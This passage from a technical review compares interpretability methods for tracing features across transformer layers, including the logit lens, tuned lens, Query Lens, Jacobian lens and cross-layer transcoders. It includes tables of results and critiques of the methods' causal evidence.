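The input scores use key features and the output scores use value features. The gains are much larger on the input side, but they may not all come from the derivatives, because Query Lens also scales the embedding differences to equal length. The logit lens baseline uses the plain embeddings, which favours tokens with long vectors. On the output side both methods use $W_U$, so the comparison is cleaner. The improvement there is modest, and the confidence intervals overlap for Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 3. Even in GPT-2,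 Query Lens finds only about four of the 25 tokens that steering promotes.

Some individual features still become much clearer. For one feature at the start of GPT-2, the logit lens lists fragments such as "resil", "ried" and "stru", while Query Lens lists "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests". When a language model rated the lists for coherence on a scale from 0 to 10, those from Query Lens scored about 1 to 2 points higher in all four models.

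The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens on the output score. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the translators learning from whole states, which combine many features, while a single feature vector has a different length and structure. But their baseline also added the translator's constant, so it was not the repaired reading $W_U T v$. Without the constant, the vector's length wouldn't affect the ranking, because doubling $v$ would double every score. The tuned lens's scores stayed close to the logit lens's, so the constant probably didn't dominate the lists, but the test doesn't show how well the matrix alone would do.

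### Where including more paths helps

In a further test on Gemma 3 1B, with a smaller autoencoder, Lee and colleagues compared the direct path alone, the direct path plus the response of each later block to the feature itself, and all paths together. These are the output scores:

| Layer | Direct path | Plus single responses | All paths | Relative variance with all paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.89 |
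| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.71 |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% | 0.51 |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 0.20 |

The repair more than quadruples the score at layer 7, but only to 4.6% of tokens. At layer 22, close to the output, the ordinary logit lens does best.

Lee and colleagues attribute the loss near the output to variance. The last column gives the share of the translated vector's average squared length that comes from variation between contexts. At layer 7 it is 0.89, so the average over contexts keeps only 11%. Ostrow and colleagues describe the same kind of cancellation in the Jacobian lens. Longer paths make it worse. If each of $n$ blocks multiplies a signal by $1 + J$, with independent responses $J$ of mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the variance with all paths is larger than with single responses by a factor of

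$$\frac{(1 + \sigma^2)^n - 1}{n\,\sigma^2}$$

For $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and 36 blocks, this is about 8.

No one choice is best for every feature. Picking the best of the three for each feature would have added another 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. But paths through two or more blocks didn't improve the average score at any of the four layers, and this suggests a repair that keeps paths separate. Leaving aside normalisation, the Jacobian of an ordinary, ungated MLP in layer $k$ is $W_{out}^k D^k W_{in}^k$, where the diagonal matrix $D^k$ holds the slope of each neuron's nonlinear function. The effect of layer $l$ on layer $m$ through this MLP is then

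$$\big(W_{in}^m W_{out}^k\big)\; D^k\; \big(W_{in}^k W_{out}^l\big)$$

Both brackets are ordinary virtual weights, and the only part that depends on the text is one number per neuron, its slope. An analyst could average the slopes over a sample of text to see which neurons carry a feature from one direction to another, without fitting a translator. The average would still hide effects that change sign between contexts, and attention would need its own terms. Lee and colleagues tested single responses only for vocabulary readings, so their results don't show how well this would work for connections between neurons.

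### Does each layer have one basis?

Using one translator for a whole layer assumes that the same map suits everything that reads the layer's states. Lee and colleagues propose instead that each later layer reads features through its own low-dimensional subspace, or channel. They call this the Subspace Channel Hypothesis.

To test it, they took 1,000 value features from every layer of GPT-2 Small except the last and computed how each later layer responds to them. For each of the 66 pairs of layers, they fitted a rank-64 map from the features to the responses. On features left out of the fit, the maps explained 57% of the responses' squared size.

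They then measured the overlap between the maps' column spaces on a scale from 0 to 1. Maps with the same responding layer overlapped by 0.57 on average, while maps with different responding layers averaged 0.15. Random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 0.08. For a given source layer, the overlap also fell as the responding layers got further apart.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. A map's column space contains its outputs, so it shows where a layer writes its responses. The directions the layer reads are in the row space, which Lee and colleagues didn't compare. A layer also uses the same output weights wherever a feature came from, so its responses should land in similar directions in any transformer.

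Even if the hypothesis is correct, selective reading by itself is not drift. An ordinary virtual weight already accounts for selective reading, because multiplying by $W_{in}$ keeps only the part of a vector that the reading component responds to.

But it would affect the choice of translator. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens translate every layer to the end of the network. Suppose layer 5 writes a feature for layer 10 to read, and layer 12 erases it. A translator to the last layer would correctly show that the feature's direction has little effect on that layer, but an analyst studying the connection between layers 5 and 10 needs a map between those two layers. A 48-layer network has 1,128 such pairs.

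One experiment with the Jacobian lens suggests that different readers use different parts of a concept's vector. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's vector into a combination of 16 lens vectors, which typically carried only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They used each part to swap the item the model had silently chosen for a new one, scaling all changes to the same size. Swaps using the lens combination put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

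The lens therefore finds the small part that matters most for naming the concept. Components with different functions may use the other 93%, most of which a repaired vocabulary reading would miss.

### A separate direction for every later layer

Cross-layer transcoders drop the assumption that all features move together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give each feature its own output direction at every later layer. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer $l$ and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

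$$a^l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^l\, x^l), \qquad \hat{y}^m = \sum_{l \le m} W_{dec}^{l \to m}\, a^l$$

Here $x^l$ is the state that layer $l$ reads, $a^l$ holds the activations of the features that read it, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between the reconstruction $\hat{y}^m$ and the real MLP output at each layer, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

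The virtual weight between a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ adds up everything the source writes before the target reads:

$$V_{st} = w_{enc,t} \cdot \sum_{l_s \le j < l_t} w_{dec,s}^{\,j}$$

Here $w_{dec,s}^{\,j}$ is the source's output direction at layer $j$. In the two-dimensional example, the plural feature would write $(1, 0)$ at layer 1 and $(-0.9, 0.9)$ at layer 2. These sum to $(0.1, 0.9)$, which equals $Tv$, but this translation is specific to the feature.

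*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains the advantage of a cross-layer transcoder over a separate transcoder for each layer. Separate transcoders tend to learn the same feature again at each layer, so it appears several times in an attribution graph. On a prompt that pairs capitals with countries, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features with separate transcoders. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in layer 1. They think the growth of the residual stream causes some of this repetition, because a model has to keep amplifying a feature for it to remain readable.

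The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. Its reconstruction error is 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features has an error of 21.7%. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with the transcoder, the model's top token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test used prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

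A transcoder's output directions are fitted to activations, so they can also reflect correlation rather than cause. If a later MLP writes something because of $c$, and $b$ is usually active at the same time, training can assign part of that output to the feature for $b$. The penalty on active features encourages this, because using an already active feature adds less to the penalty than activating another one.

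Even an accurate reconstruction can skip steps in the computation. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and they then strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction also happens in the original model, their cross-layer transcoder misrepresents the mechanism.

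Their graphs also use the attention patterns recorded on a prompt without explaining them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a repeated "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" matters, but not that the model found it by matching the second "Aunt" to the first. Key composition can reveal this kind of matching. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training these transcoders, also keeps attention fixed. It trains on reconstruction error as a proxy for how much of the model's computation the features explain, because optimising that share directly gave unstable results.

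Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by switching off features in the original model while holding attention patterns fixed. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This test mainly checks longer chains of effects, because direct effects are almost certain to agree when the graph and the intervention use the same fixed weights.

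In a broader test, they made the same changes to the original model and to its replacement. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The responses then diverged quickly over later layers, especially in size. Drift should matter most between distant layers, where the replacement is worst at predicting the original's responses.

Training also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

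They suggest a cheaper design in which all features share one linear map from each layer to the next, and think it might keep most of the benefit. This would also be a good test of whether drift is a change of basis. If shared maps did almost as well as separate directions, the layers would be moving most features together. If they did much worse, the features would be moving in different ways that no shared map could fit.

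### Autoencoders on translated states

The tuned lens's translators didn't qualitatively change what Lawson and colleagues found about how long features stay active. They did change the quality of the multi-layer autoencoder's reconstructions, which the researchers returned to their original layers by inverting the translation:

| Model | Unexplained variance: original | Unexplained variance: translated | Added loss: original | Added loss: translated |
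|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 9.7% | 3.0% | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Pythia-160m | 10.6% | 8.8% | 0.432 | −0.080 |
| Pythia-410m | 8.1% | 7.3% | 0.414 | 0.827 |

The added loss measures how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its own state. The unexplained variance fell in all three models, but Lawson and colleagues measured it on the translated states. A translator can lower this variance by shrinking directions that are hard to reconstruct, without preserving more of what the model uses.

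The added loss is a better guide to faithfulness, and it doubled in the largest model. The translator's inverse may be responsible, because it magnifies errors along any direction the translator shrinks. The negative added loss for Pythia-160m doesn't indicate faithfulness either, because a perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged.

### The repairs compared

| Repair | Data in the main study | What is fitted | Paths included | Causal evidence | What is lost |
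|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression map | 9,000 sentences | A matrix that predicts the later state | All, mixed with correlations | Real layers could use some translated states | The difference between cause and correlation |
| Tuned lens | 66 million tokens | An affine map that predicts the final output | All, mixed with correlations | Directions that matter to the lens also matter to the model | Intermediate steps |
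| Stitching layer trained on the final output | Labelled images | A map that keeps the output accurate | Any that restore the output | None, since stitches also work between unrelated networks | The states that normally occur |
| Jacobian lens | 128,000 tokens | Nothing (averaged derivatives) | All, including effects on later positions | Swapping concepts changed 70% of two-step answers as expected in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Effects that cancel between contexts |
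| Query Lens | About 33,000 tokens | Nothing (derivatives on sampled text) | All, or single responses only | Predicts the effects of steering better than the logit lens, except near the output | Separate paths, when all are combined |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 3 to 16 billion tokens | Features with one output direction per later layer | Direct paths and paths through MLPs | Rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of switching off features | How attention patterns form, and some intermediate steps |

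Most of this causal evidence concerns the model's output. Only the tests of cross-layer transcoders measured how one internal feature affects another, and the transcoders' predictions got worse with distance. The case for repaired vocabulary readings is therefore stronger than the case for repaired virtual weights. To test repaired virtual weights, a researcher could change an early neuron's output, let the layers in between respond, and measure the change in a later neuron's input. Comparing that change with $W_{in}^m\, T\, W_{out}^l$ for each translator, and for no translation ($T = I$), would show whether any repair improves on the original weights.
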